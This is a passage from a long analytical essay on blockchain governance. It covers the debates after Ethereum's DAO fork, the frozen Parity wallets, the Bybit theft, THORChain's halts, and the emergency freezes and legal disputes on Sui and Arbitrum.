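Some scholars have focused less on whether the fork was right than on what it revealed about who governs a blockchain. In *Now the Code Runs Itself*, Reijers, Wuisman and colleagues (2018) interpret the fork through a dispute between two early twentieth-century legal theorists. Hans Kelsen held that a law is valid if people made it by the proper procedure, whatever its content. A blockchain similarly validates transactions by their form, regardless of whether they are fair. Carl Schmitt objected that rules presuppose normal conditions. He argued that in an emergency somebody has to decide that the rules no longer apply, and that this person is the real sovereign. Reijers and colleagues distance themselves from Schmitt, who embraced Nazism, but treat his objection as a serious test for any system that is supposed to run itself.

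They find four likenesses between the affair and what Schmitt called a state of exception:

- The theft disrupted normal conditions, much as a financial crisis does.
- No existing procedure could deal with it.
- Developers in a closed channel in effect declared an emergency when they worked to halt trading.
- The fork established a new order.

They also note that many constitutions say who may act in an emergency and for how long, while Ethereum had no such rules and no public offices such as president or judge. They argue that private interests fill the gap, because a system that recognizes only correct procedure has no agreed idea of the common good, and in a crisis the most influential groups supply one. By their account, those groups in 2016 were the developers, the Foundation and large investors in The DAO.

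This reading fits the first days of the crisis better than the fork itself. Developers could press a few exchanges in private, but they could not compel anyone to install the fork, and a minority of miners refused and stayed on the original chain. "New legal order" is also too strong for a change that left Ethereum's general rules as they were. The crisis did change what people knew about those rules. Van de Sande told IBTimes that he had wanted a fork to be technically impossible, and that debating it had shown that it "is, and will always be possible", whether or not anyone went through with it.

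DuPont came to a similar view after collecting 73 discussions, mainly from Reddit, and sorting their contents by theme. Before the attack, many writers expected code to replace negotiation. After it, he found, governance went back to relying on existing relationships, as people who already knew one another argued and exerted influence. He warns that Reddit probably overrepresents idealists and underrepresents investors who care only about profit, so his study is better evidence of how the community argued than of how many people held each view.

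David Treat, who ran blockchain work for banks at the consulting firm Accenture, was not attached to immutability and expected clients to need corrections one day. He asked Hackett, "Who has the right and ability to make a change?" He thought people should settle that well before anything went wrong.

### What became of the predictions

Ethereum came to be worth far more than Classic, although opponents of the fork had expected it to lose value. Yago had warned of this, and Krawisz wrote in *Who Controls Ethereum?* that he hoped to finish the article before Classic "sucks all value out of" the forked chain. In September 2016 a Classic coin cost about 8% as much as an ether, and by April 2026 all of Classic's coins together were worth far less than 1% of Ethereum's, according to Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again*. By then Ethereum, worth about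 $1.5 billion at the time of the theft, was the second-largest cryptocurrency. Reijers and colleagues report, however, that ether's price took close to a year to regain its earlier level.

These prices don't show whether the fork was right, because breaking a promise is sometimes profitable. They refute Yago's prediction that ether would become worthless, but they only weakly test the milder claim that the fork reduced trust in Ethereum somewhat. Ethereum grew for many reasons, and it might have grown more without the fork. Classic is a poor comparison, since it lost the Foundation's support and most of the miners on the day it became a separate chain. For the same reason, its price of $1 does not confirm Mark's forecast that ether would be worth $0.50 if the theft were allowed to stand.

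The predictions about precedent are easier to check. In October 2025, Blockworks' *'Code is law,' revisited, in new feature doc* still described the DAO fork as Ethereum's only real contentious hard fork. It did not count a 2022 split, in which some miners kept running an older version after Ethereum stopped using mining. Before that split, Fortune (2022) quoted Buterin as expecting it to do no significant harm. Ethereum has not gone on to rescue a series of other victims, as BitMEX imagined, and no government has obtained a DAO-style fork from it.

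Sirer can count this as support for his claim that the fork would set no precedent. But it is weak evidence of restraint, because the record would look the same if the community had lost the ability to intervene. On the day of the fork, Buterin told CoinDesk that users had been "lucky" to have time to respond and might not have it again, and that forks would become harder as the community grew.

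## Parity, Bybit and THORChain: when the community declined to intervene or could not agree

The Ethereum community's next major decision about whether to intervene involved about 514,000 ether that its owners could no longer access. Nobody had stolen the ether or made a rival claim to it, and a small change to the ledger would have restored access. If the 2016 fork had made the community more willing to intervene, it would be expected to grant this request. People argued over it for more than a year, and the community never made the change.

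### A shared library that anyone could delete

Parity Technologies, a company started by the Ethereum co-founder Gavin Wood, offered a multi-signature wallet, a smart contract that pays out only when several owners approve. Companies liked that requirement. Parity put most of the code in one shared contract, called a library, instead of copying the full program into every wallet. Each wallet held its own ether and its own list of owners, but it had to call the library to do anything with them.

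The library that failed dated from 20 July 2017, when Parity replaced its wallet code after an earlier theft. The library was built like a wallet, so it had no owner until somebody ran its set-up function. According to the law firm Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted*, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub pointed this out in early August and recommended that Parity run the function itself, but the company never did.

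*CLUE* (2020), a study of cryptocurrency that nobody can move, describes how a user called devops199 ran the set-up function instead, on 6 November, and became the library's owner. The user then called a function named "kill", which deleted the library. Every wallet that relied on it stopped working. The ledger still showed the ether in the right wallets, but none of them could send it. Their other tokens were stuck too, because a wallet without its library could not call the token contracts.

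The user, devops199, reported the problem in a public GitHub post, *anyone can kill your contract*, and wrote, "I accidentally killed it." *CLUE* calls devops199 an attacker. Whatever the intention, devops199 gained nothing, because nobody could now spend the money.

Early estimates of the loss were close to $300 million, but Parity's own report put it at about half that, as Vice noted. The company confirmed that 513,774.16 ether was frozen in 587 wallets, worth $162 million at the time, according to IBTimes UK's *Ethereum wallet firm was warned about critical bug*. The largest victim was Polkadot, another of Wood's projects. O'Leary (2017) valued its frozen ether at $98 million, and The Block's *Ethereum's coming-of-age moment* (2019) puts the amount at 306,000 ether, about 60% of the total.

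### A repair that moved no money

Each wallet still pointed to the library's old address, so restoring working code there would make all 587 wallets work again. This would not move any ether or undo any past transaction, whereas the 2016 fork had taken 12 million ether out of named accounts. The repair still required a hard fork, because Ethereum's rules provided no way to restore a deleted contract.

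Parity did not push for a quick fix. *‘Plenty of Time’* (O'Leary, 2017), published three days after the accident, reported that Parity's Afri Schoedon suggested including a fix in Constantinople, an upgrade planned for 2018. If the matter stayed controversial, he said, Parity would let users install the upgrade with or without the fix. Nick Johnson, an Ethereum Foundation developer giving his personal view, said that "unlike the DAO, there's no ticking clock" and that the community could take as long as it needed.

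Before Parity published its proposal, three other developers tried to write a general procedure for such cases. Ethereum's developers discuss changes in numbered documents called Ethereum Improvement Proposals, or EIPs. Phifer, Levy and Youngblom (2018), in *EIP-867*, observed that requests to recover funds almost never succeeded, partly because each one was improvised and judging it was subjective. They wanted every request to follow the same steps:

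1. The applicants explain why the correction is justified and why no directly affected party is likely to challenge it.
2. They publish a short program that works out exactly which changes to make, so that reviewers can run it and get the same result.
3. The program produces a file that Ethereum's software applies at a chosen block. The file can do only two things, move ether between addresses or install code at an address, and if one change fails, they all fail.

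In their example of a good request, a company had published the wrong address for a token sale, and 328 people had sent 501 ether to it. It was effectively impossible that anybody held the key to that address. A customer who wanted a refund because a supplier "did a lousy job" would not qualify, since that was one person's word against another's.

Setting a general standard before anyone knows who will apply answers part of the objection that the 2016 fork had written particular people into the rules. But the standard covers only cases with "no disagreement about the right outcome between directly affected parties". Opponents of recovery thought every ether holder was affected, since they all relied on the ledger staying as it was. Phifer and colleagues had in effect excluded these opponents from the dispute, and their procedure could not persuade them. It also left open which requests Ethereum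 should accept.

The proposal led Yoichi Hirai, an Ethereum editor, to resign. He was one of six people who could admit changes to the official collection, and he had made more contributions in the previous year than the other five combined. He first blocked EIP-867 for conflicting with "the Ethereum philosophy", a test in the editors' guidelines. He then withdrew that objection and resigned, citing a Japanese law against creating false data to interfere with other people's affairs. "I cannot ignore the penal code," he wrote in a comment quoted in CoinDesk's *Ethereum Developer Resigns as Code Editor Citing Legal Concerns* (2018). It is not clear that the law would have applied to him, but his worry was reasonable because an identifiable volunteer is easier to prosecute than a community.

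### The argument over EIP-999

On 4 April 2018 Schoedon published Parity's own request, EIP-999. By then the frozen ether was worth over $320 million, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Evolving Debate Over EIP-999*.

Many opponents blamed the DAO fork for starting the argument. In phiferd's forum thread, *EIP-867*, one participant called the DAO recovery a mistake that had "opened a can of worms". Another predicted that each recovery would become a precedent for the next, until something like a central government chose which transactions were valid.

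A critic in *EIP-999*, the thread about Parity's request, was more concerned with corruption. If a group can decide whose mistakes to reverse, people with a lot to recover have a reason to bribe it or to flood social media with support. The critic did not accuse Parity of this, but asked how much it would be rational for Parity and Polkadot to spend on such efforts. Polkadot's share alone was worth about $190 million at April's prices.

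People could support recovery without approving of the DAO fork. One supporter in *EIP-867* had nearly left for Ethereum Classic in 2016 because the fork looked like institutional theft, a kind of forced refund. They valued blockchains for preventing seizures by the powerful, "not because they enable me to shoot myself in the foot". Restoring Parity's library, by contrast, would have taken nothing from anyone. Other supporters argued that the network had a duty to act whenever a bug was plain and fixing it would do less harm than leaving it. Opponents replied that people who had lost thousands of ether by mistyping an address could make the same argument.

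Smaller claims did arrive. The same month, somebody posted a GitHub request, *Modify Contract Code at 0xfb4f9E002763b9D8A48EFcE8AB8A33e4d3bC9efC*, to change one contract and recover 4 ether. A commenter doubted that the sum justified altering the ledger but thought such an extreme case might help decide "where the line is". The critics were right that one rescue encourages people to ask for others, but that does not mean the others will be granted.

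The website Etherchain ran a poll on EIP-999, weighting each vote by the ether in the voter's wallet, and a slim majority opposed the rescue. Brave New Coin's *Parity Tech has ‘no intention of splitting Ethereum’ over 513,000 stranded ETH* reported critics' complaints that people could game the poll by moving coins between wallets, and that holders who kept their coins offline were unlikely to vote. The proposal lost even though the victims could vote with the frozen ether itself, including Polkadot's 306,000. The poll was too unreliable to establish what most holders wanted, but it also gave Parity no mandate for the rescue.

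Parity then announced that it had no intention of splitting the chain. In early 2019 Ryan Zurrer, director of the foundation that had hired Parity to build Polkadot, asked for a properly announced vote that included more kinds of wallet, and the quarrel started again. EIP-867 is now listed as "stagnant".

Ethereum eventually addressed the cause by restricting SELFDESTRUCT, the instruction that deletes a contract. The Ethereum Foundation commissioned a study of proposals to do this, Dedaub's *Removal of SELFDESTRUCT* (2023). The instruction now deletes code only if it runs in the same transaction that created the contract, as a later Ethereum Improvement Proposal confirms. Parity's library was more than three months old when devops199 deleted it, so its code would have survived under this rule. The change applies equally to every contract and does not unlock the 587 wallets.

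### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* puts the loss at $1.46 billion. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until the Binance theft of 2026. *RiskTagger* (2025) reports that two days earlier the hackers had broken into the systems of Safe Wallet, whose software Bybit used, and altered the web page on which Bybit's staff approved transfers. The staff then signed what looked like a routine transaction but in fact replaced the code that controlled the exchange's wallet, which let the hackers empty it.

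Some reports gave the whole sum as the value of the 401,000 stolen ether, but *RiskTagger* values that ether at $1.07 billion. The rest was about 113,000 tokens of three kinds that represent ether. The total of roughly 514,000 coins happens to be almost exactly what Parity's users had lost.

Within a day people were asking whether Ethereum would undo the theft. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said he wasn't sure it was one man's decision and that perhaps there should be a vote, according to DL News' *Bybit’s $1.5bn loss rekindles Ethereum blockchain rollback chatter, critics say unlikely*. Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of the exchange BitMEX and a large holder of ether, publicly asked Buterin whether he would support a rollback, and said he would back one himself because "we already voted no on immutability in 2016". DL News took this as a joke, but it was also an appeal to precedent, and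 nine years after the fork it persuaded hardly anyone. CoinDesk (2025) reworked its story the next day to explain what "rollback" meant.

### Why Ethereum could not easily reverse it

A true rollback would have discarded honest transactions that other systems had already acted on. Suppose that, an hour after the theft, someone deposited 1,000 ether in a bridge, a service that locks coins on one blockchain and issues matching claims on another. A rollback would remove the deposit but leave the claims in circulation with no ether backing them. Lending programs and trading pools on Ethereum depend on one another's balances in similar ways. Because of this entanglement, a reversal harms more people as the number of honest transactions that depend on the ledger's state grows.

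Moving balances out of named accounts, as Ethereum did in 2016, would have spared uninvolved users only while the thieves still held the ether. Once they sold it to a trading pool, it belonged to the pool's depositors. Ethereum could then have taken it from those depositors or created new ether for Bybit at every other holder's expense. It could not have recovered the bitcoin that the thieves received in exchange, because a blockchain can change only its own history, as Daodu (2026) notes in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*, which discusses another case.

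The stolen money was not all entangled at first. *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation*, from the think tank CSIS, estimates that the thieves laundered at least $160 million, about 11% of the total, within 48 hours. If the true figure was close to that minimum, most of the money was still within reach when Hayes asked his question. But Ethereum had no way to act within two days. The 2016 fork took 33 days, and even the failed freeze before it gave miners six days to install the software. A fork also has to be public, because thousands of independent operators must choose to install it, so the thieves could have seen which accounts were listed and emptied them. The DAO's thief could see the list too, but had to wait out a delay in the fund's code before withdrawing the money.

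By 26 February 2025, when the FBI published *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, the thieves had converted part of the money to bitcoin and other assets and spread it across thousands of addresses on several blockchains.

The political case for a rollback was also weak. Blockworks' *The Ethereum 'rollback' idea was a joke* argues that Bybit's security had failed, not a smart contract. Thieves could have taken bitcoin the same way, it says, and nobody asks Bitcoin to reverse thefts from exchanges. The article lists earlier losses that Ethereum had let stand, including $620 million that North Korean hackers took from the Ronin bridge in 2022. The community had not rescued even one of Ethereum's own co-founders in the Parity affair, so the writer saw no reason to expect it to do more for Bybit.

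The article goes too far when it says Ethereum "just demonstrated its credible neutrality". It first calls intervention technically infeasible but later acknowledges that a rollback is possible in an existential crisis. To the extent that Ethereum couldn't have helped, its failure to help is weak evidence of its principles. The Parity case is better evidence because the repair was easy.

### THORChain's three halts

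The thieves still had to exchange a great deal of ether, and many of their swaps went through THORChain, a network that lets people trade a coin on one blockchain for a coin on another without opening an account. Its node operators jointly control a store of coins on each blockchain. To swap ether for bitcoin, a customer sends ether to the Ethereum store, the nodes confirm that it has arrived, and together they sign a payment from the Bitcoin store. Unlike Ethereum's validators, THORChain's node operators can halt trading in a single asset while the rest of the network keeps running.

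While the money stolen from Bybit was passing through THORChain, the network's operators halted ether trading three times. They reopened it after a vote of 19 nodes to 18. The other 53 of the 90 nodes took no recorded position. *LOCARD* (2026), a study of how to trace money between blockchains, found a surge in swaps from ether to bitcoin between 1 and 3 March, soon after trading resumed. The study traced only part of the laundering network, starting from one of the thieves' addresses, so we can't tell from the surge how much of the traffic was stolen money.

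Operators who wanted to stay open had a serious argument. Halting ether trading stops every customer, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Operators could instead refuse particular addresses, and the FBI had published about 50, but the stolen money was already spread across thousands, and a thief can create a new address in seconds for free. Screening would therefore have inconvenienced the thieves more than it stopped them. Somebody would also have had to maintain the list. Operators who accept one government's list will find it hard to explain why they refuse another's, and people who use such a network to escape an abusive government would have reason to leave. Ethereum's validators had also processed the same stolen ether, and few people held them responsible.

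That last comparison is unfair to the validators. None of them could have stopped the money alone, and they had no quick procedure for stopping it together. THORChain's node operators had such a procedure and had just used it three times. They were also paying the thieves bitcoin from stores they controlled, after the FBI had publicly asked bridges and similar services to block these transactions. A mistaken halt would have delayed honest customers or sent them to another service, whereas a mistaken hard fork can take people's property. People who know about a serious harm and could stop it with little sacrifice are usually held partly responsible if they let it continue. A halt would not have returned Bybit's money, and the thieves might have found another route, but it would have given exchanges and investigators more time.

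A later episode weakens the claim that halting goes against the nature of such a network. In 2026, a change to a single Ethereum block led THORChain to pay out twice on one deposit. Maldonado (2026) reported in *THORChain reabre 10 de 13 cadenas tras el bug de reembolso* that ten of the thirteen blockchains it serves were open again by 5 November. A defender of neutrality can answer that repairing a fault protects everyone equally, while stopping a thief means judging a customer. The distinction is real, but it leaves operators in the awkward position of halting more readily for their own losses than for other people's.

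The 19 nodes that prevailed were 21% of the network. Most operators stayed silent, so the result depended on which outcome the procedure treated as the default. If reopening ether trading had required a majority of all 90 nodes, it would have stayed closed. If halting it had required the same majority, 18 nodes could not have kept it closed.

### How these cases differed from The DAO

| | The DAO | Parity | Bybit | THORChain |
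|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins at stake | 3.6 million stolen, 12 million moved by the fork | 513,774 | About 514,000, including related tokens | Part of the Bybit haul |
| Who lost | An estimated 10,000 to 20,000 investors | Owners of 587 wallets, with 60% in one project | One exchange | Bybit, not the operators who voted |
| When the money could move | After weeks | Never | At once | At each swap |
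| Honest users an override would disturb | Few | Almost none | Everyone, in a rollback | Ether traders, during a halt |
| Time to decide | 34 days | Unlimited | Hours or days | Hours or days |

The decisions fit the share of all ether involved better than the dollar losses. The DAO thief held roughly 4% of all ether, while the Parity and Bybit losses were each well under 1%. In dollars, Bybit lost nearly thirty times as much as The DAO's investors, by the usual $50 million estimate of the 2016 theft. Many holders in 2016 feared for the currency itself, but nobody could plausibly claim that losses from 587 Parity wallets or one exchange threatened it.

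Entanglement with other people's transactions explains why the Bybit theft was not reversed, but a Parity rescue would have disturbed almost nobody. Two differences from The DAO probably mattered more in Parity's case. The DAO's losses fell on thousands of people, many of them active in the community, while most of Parity's fell on a project close to the company that had ignored the warning. The DAO also had a deadline, so people who disliked both options still had to pick one. Parity's supporters thought unlimited time would help them build agreement, but it also meant that no one had to agree, and opponents could block a rescue simply by continuing to object.

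## Freeze first, vote later: Sui in 2025 and Arbitrum in 2026

Sui in May 2025 and Arbitrum in April and October 2026 acted much faster against thieves than Ethereum could after the Bybit theft. On these younger networks, a small group could freeze the stolen money first and leave a wider vote to decide where it should go. This saved money that Ethereum would probably have lost. On Arbitrum, it also left disputed property in the hands of identifiable people, whom lawyers soon found.

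### The theft from Cetus

Sui is a blockchain with 113 validators. Each validator's influence depends on its stake, the SUI coins that it and its supporters have pledged. The network's largest exchange, Cetus, was a set of smart contracts that let people trade against shared pools of coins. On 22 May 2025 an attacker drained about $223 million from Cetus. According to Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test*, the contracts miscalculated the value of deposits, so the attacker could deposit nearly worthless tokens and withdraw valuable ones.

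The attacker moved about $60 million to other blockchains, out of the validators' reach. Roughly $162 million was still in two accounts on Sui, and the validators froze it by ignoring transactions from those accounts. Their software reads a file called a deny list and refuses transactions from the addresses on it. In *How Did Sui Freeze $160M from a Hacker?*, Haotian compares the result to a bank card that every cash machine rejects.

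Ignoring the accounts could lock the coins but not return them, because moving them required a signature made with the attacker's private key, the secret number that controls an account. Mysten Labs, the company that created Sui, proposed a code change that would let a chosen recovery transaction skip the signature check. Users protested, and the company withdrew the proposal within hours.

A few days later, Sui's validators approved something very similar. The protest had led to a vote and a published specification, but the coins still moved without their holder's signature.

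### What the validators approved

The Sui Foundation, which supports the network's development, described the upgrade in advance. For each of the attacker's two accounts, the new software would contain the account's address, a second address allowed to act in its place, and the digest (a cryptographic fingerprint) of a single transaction. If anyone altered the amount or the recipient, the digest would no longer match and validators would reject the transaction. The exception therefore covered only two known transfers, but it still wrote particular accounts and a particular outcome into the rules, as Ethereum's 2016 fork had.

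The coins were to go to a wallet that needed four of six keys to make a payment. Cetus, the Foundation and OtterSec, a security auditor, held two each. Cetus would propose payments to its users, OtterSec would check them against the published plan, and the Foundation would sign only if another signer could not. That last condition was only a promise, since Cetus and the Foundation together held four keys and could have paid out without OtterSec.

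Voting opened on 27 May and could last up to seven days. The proposal would pass if validators with more than half of the stake voted yes or no and the yes votes outweighed the no votes, so validators with just over a quarter of the stake could have passed it. The vote closed on 29 May, as soon as the two-day minimum was up, with 90.9% voting yes. Jakobson reports in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* that fewer than 1% of validators voted no.

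This is much better evidence of support than Ethereum's low-turnout poll of 2016, but only of support among validators. Ordinary holders could take part only by moving their stake to a validator who agreed with them, and they had just two days to find out how their validator had voted and make the move.

The options also favoured a yes. A "no" would block the upgrade without lifting the freeze, so validators were choosing between repaying the victims and leaving $162 million locked in a thief's accounts. A validator who thought the freeze itself was wrong had no way to vote against it.

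### Whether the Foundation controls the validators

While the coins were frozen, a Sui Foundation representative told Blockworks that neither the Foundation nor Mysten Labs could block addresses or "control" validators. Taken literally, this is probably true, because the deny list is a file on each validator's own machine and the operator can edit it.

The analyst 0x_Todd, whose note accompanies Haotian's, thinks the literal truth is misleading. By his account, Sui's developers publish the list and most validators adopt it automatically, though he is relying on what he has heard and gives no count. The speed of the freeze is some evidence for this, because 113 operators are unlikely to have separately picked the same two accounts at once. It doesn't show that anyone gave them orders, since most validators presumably wanted to stop the theft anyway. A better test would be a request they disliked.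 The closest case was the withdrawn code change, which Mysten Labs dropped before validators had to decide whether to install it.

The Foundation has financial influence over validators too. It stakes its own coins through them and can move those coins elsewhere, so a validator who depended on them would have a reason to stay on good terms. Excluding the Foundation's stake from the count did not remove that reason. Blockworks notes that a validator needed a bond of 30 million SUI, then worth about $114 million, and jokes that a strong hint from the Foundation might work like a gun to the head, but the bond alone gives the Foundation no such hold. The Foundation also organized the vote, lent Cetus money for the repayments and held two of the six keys.

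The Foundation probably cannot command validators but can expect them to follow it when the case is clear. Somebody deciding whether to keep money on Sui may not care much about the difference. Marc Zeller, who led governance work at the lending service Aave, wrote that Aave would "never deploy on Sui". He objected to the power itself, since nobody disputed that the coins were stolen. A power to override causes this kind of distrust for as long as it exists, even if nobody uses it.

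### Arbitrum's Security Council

Arbitrum One is a "layer 2" network, which processes transactions cheaply and records the results on Ethereum. Holders of its token, ARB, govern it by voting and are together called the Arbitrum DAO. Unlike Sui, Arbitrum had decided beforehand who could act in an emergency. Its Security Council has twelve named members, and nine signatures are enough to replace the network's core contracts immediately. Token holders elect six of the members every six months, according to BeInCrypto's *ArbitrumDAO Sends ARB Price Soaring With New Security Council Election* (2026).

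The council's job is to pause or upgrade the network in critical incidents and to act when ordinary governance is too slow, according to DEXTools' *Arbitrum DAO Elects New Security Council May 21, 2026* (2026). The DAO's constitution also requires the council to explain its actions afterwards. After intervening in September 2024, the council published *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report*, which cites section 3 of the constitution as the reason for describing and justifying what it did.

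In that intervention, the council fixed two flaws that could have let somebody stop ordinary users from transacting. *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) records that in October 2025 the council learned of another bug at 12:23 p.m. and had finished the upgrade by 2:30 p.m. Repairs like these take nothing from anyone, and few people would want to wait weeks for a vote on them. But because the council can replace the core contracts, it can also make changes that go far beyond repairs.

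### The first seizure, April 2026

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its customers have deposited. On 18 April 2026 attackers forged a message to the bridge that carries rsETH between blockchains. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, an analysis by the London law firm Travers Smith, explains that the bridge relied on a single verifier. Once that verifier approved the message, the attackers received 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, with no ether behind it. They used it as collateral to borrow real ether, and about 30,766 ether of the proceeds, worth some $71 million, ended up on Arbitrum.

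Two days after the theft the council took that ether from the attackers' account. The council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes three steps:

1. The council replaced the Inbox, the contract on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum, with a version that had one extra function.
2. It used the function to send Arbitrum a transaction that appeared to come from the thief's account. This transferred the ether to an address that only a vote of the DAO can empty.
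3. It put the original Inbox back.

All three steps ran inside one Ethereum transaction, so they had to succeed or fail together, and nobody else could use the extra function in between. The council called this a freeze, but it went further than Sui's because it moved the ether out of the account that had held it.

The council's report dates the freeze to 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on 21 April. That must be a day late, since The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 a.m. on the 21st. Even on the earlier date, the freeze came more than two days after the theft. A council member quoted by Travers Smith described "countless hours of debates", with input from law enforcement. The council succeeded partly because the thieves were slow to move the ether, which they could have done at any point in that time.

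On Arbitrum's forum, most of the first people to reply thanked the council. Robby Greenfield contrasted the council with Aave, where the attackers had used their worthless rsETH as collateral and voting had been too slow to change the lending rules before the damage spread. He thought the seizure was right, but pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address, and that nothing limited this ability to recovering stolen money. Others asked what conditions would justify using it again and whether the authorities had requested the seizure.

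### The Binance theft

The council used the method again six months later. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, according to *Binance Abu Dhabi mega-injunction ‘one of largest freezing orders ever made’* (Nagraj, 2026). Tether and Circle, which issue tokens that track the dollar, began to blacklist stolen balances within an hour. The analysis firm Elliptic estimated that the two companies and Arbitrum's council together froze about 44% of the money (Basis Desk, *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds*, 2026).

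At 8:08 a.m. on 30 October, Hong Kong time, Arbitrum's council moved 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB out of an account linked to the theft. In *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, Brooks (2026) valued them at about $30 million, less than half a percent of what Binance had lost. The ARB also mattered because its holders govern the network. The thieves held about half the minimum quorum of 150 million ARB for changing Arbitrum's core contracts.

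Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) adds two technical details. An account's transactions are numbered consecutively, and the forced transfers used up the next numbers, which voided any transfers the thieves had already signed under those numbers. The council also restored the Inbox before the transaction ended, so anyone who inspected the contract afterwards would find nothing unusual, although Ethereum's event logs record the change.

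On 5 November Binance asked the DAO to hand over the ether and ARB. It had already covered its customers' losses from an emergency fund and its own money, and wanted the coins to offset that cost. 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), a report from Taiwan, sets out the terms. Three Binance companies would cover unlimited legal costs for council members, the Arbitrum Foundation and Offchain Labs, the company that develops Arbitrum. The transfer would stop if a court forbade it. The release would use the council's own method, a temporary function in the Inbox that sends a transaction from the holding address.

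The council had needed one transaction to take the coins, but voters need about seven weeks to release them. Goverland, a site that tracks such votes, gives this timetable for the KelpDAO ether, and Binance's request followed the same procedure:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Discussion on the forum | 7 |
| Preliminary vote | 7 |
| Delay before the binding vote | 3 |
| Binding vote | 14, or up to 16 if quorum comes late |
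| Waiting period on Arbitrum | 8 |
| Passing the decision to Ethereum | At least 7 |
| Waiting period on Ethereum | 3 |
| Total | About 49 |

CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that the binding vote reached quorum on 2 December, with 160.6 million ARB in favour. Voting was due to close on 4 December. If the vote passed, the last three stages would keep the coins where they were until at least 22 December.

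### Who carries the risk of a mistake

Freezing money quickly and releasing it slowly makes sense if the council has picked the right account, because victims wait a few weeks for money they would otherwise have lost. But Travers Smith raises the possibility that investigators could trace stolen coins to the wrong address. An innocent owner's money would then be at an address that only voters can open, and the owner would have to win a vote with at least 150 million ARB behind it to get the money back. If too few people voted, the money would stay there. As on Sui, the vote decides where the money goes, and nobody has to confirm that the freeze was justified.

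Capozzalo and Russo (2026), in *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?*, propose reversing that default. A council would publish objective triggers in advance, such as a standard for tracing funds to parties under sanctions. Voters would have to ratify each use within a fixed period, or the money would go back automatically.

An automatic reversal would protect an innocent owner, but it could also return stolen money to a thief because too few people voted. By 2 December the yes votes on Binance's request exceeded the minimum by only about 7%. If reversal had been automatic with the same quorum, slightly lower turnout could have sent $30 million back to the people who stole it. A lower quorum for ratifying a seizure than for changing the network's core contracts would reduce that risk.

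### What courts can do with the power

Capozzalo and Russo also report the critics' main fear, which is that a council that acted against North Korean hackers might next target a dissident or anyone else named in a subpoena. Michael Egorov, who founded the exchange Curve, said that a network whose council can freeze anyone is "not neutral infrastructure". Aryan Sheikhalian of the investment firm CMT Digital had expressed a similar concern a year earlier. He told Jakobson that Sui's validators had not threatened decentralization, because they had reached a consensus of their own, but that acting on a government's request "would have been a different story".

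The first court papers reached Arbitrum eleven days after the April seizure. Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, a thread on Arbitrum's forum about releasing the ether, posted a restraining notice that a federal court in New York had authorized him to serve on "Arbitrum DAO". He represented people who had won judgments against North Korea totaling about $877 million before interest. They argued that North Korea had an interest in the ether because its hackers had taken it, so the country's creditors could claim it. The notice forbade any transfer and warned that disobedience was punishable as contempt of court.

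A reply in the *[Constitutional] AIP* thread objected that a thief never owns what he steals, so the ether still belonged to KelpDAO's depositors. That seems the better argument, but no voter could be sure that the court would accept it. Bankless' *arbitrum dao approves 70m eth release despite court imposed restraining order* warned DAO members of possible unlimited personal liability. Another participant in the *[Constitutional] AIP* thread abstained from the preliminary vote because of the legal risk. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reported that the release still passed that vote, with 90.96% in favor and the rest abstaining.

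On 8 May the judge allowed the DAO to vote to send the ether to Aave LLC, an American company that would hold it under the same restraint, according to Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP*. She did not decide who should finally have it. She wrote in her order that nobody would violate the notice by voting or taking part in the transfer. The Arbitrum Foundation's *[Constitutional] AIP* post quoted that passage when it urged the DAO to go ahead.

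The council had moved the ether to an address that voters controlled, without an order from the court. That move allowed the creditors to reach it, because while the thieves held the key, there was nobody to serve with legal papers. Any system that freezes money first and decides later will create a period in which a known group holds property that several parties may want. For KelpDAO's victims, that meant delay and uncertainty. Yet a judge is arguably better placed than token holders to decide who owns stolen property, and this one acted within a week of receiving Aave's motion.

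Travers Smith describes an English case from 2023 that gives the critics stronger evidence. Thieves had stolen $320 million from the Wormhole bridge in February 2022 and deposited some of the proceeds in Oasis, an application that holds coins in smart contracts. An affiliate of the trading firm Jump Crypto persuaded the High Court to order Oazo Apps, the company behind Oasis, to use a known flaw in those contracts to take the coins out without the depositor's key. Oazo had apparently never meant to have the power to do this.

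A court can take account of a power that was kept secret or acquired by accident, because what matters is whether someone can use it. Demonstrating the power in public makes it easier for a claimant to prove that it exists. In *Tulip Trading*, a case about bitcoin that its owner could no longer access, the claimant argued that Bitcoin's developers had enough control over its software to owe owners a legal duty. The Court of Appeal decided only that the argument deserved a trial. Travers Smith, which acted in the case, reads the judgment as making the outcome depend on how much control someone has. Arbitrum's council has published a step-by-step account of how it moved an account's ether without the key, so its members would find it hard to argue in court that they lacked the power to do so.

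The Binance theft showed that a court has more power over some parties than others. On 18 November 2026 Binance obtained two injunctions from the courts of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone. The injunctions required 18 firms, including Circle, to keep about $2.85 billion frozen until a hearing on 1 December, according to Basis Desk's *Binance Wins Abu Dhabi Court Order to Recover Frozen Hack Assets* (2026). Some of the firms had wanted a formal legal basis before they gave anything back.

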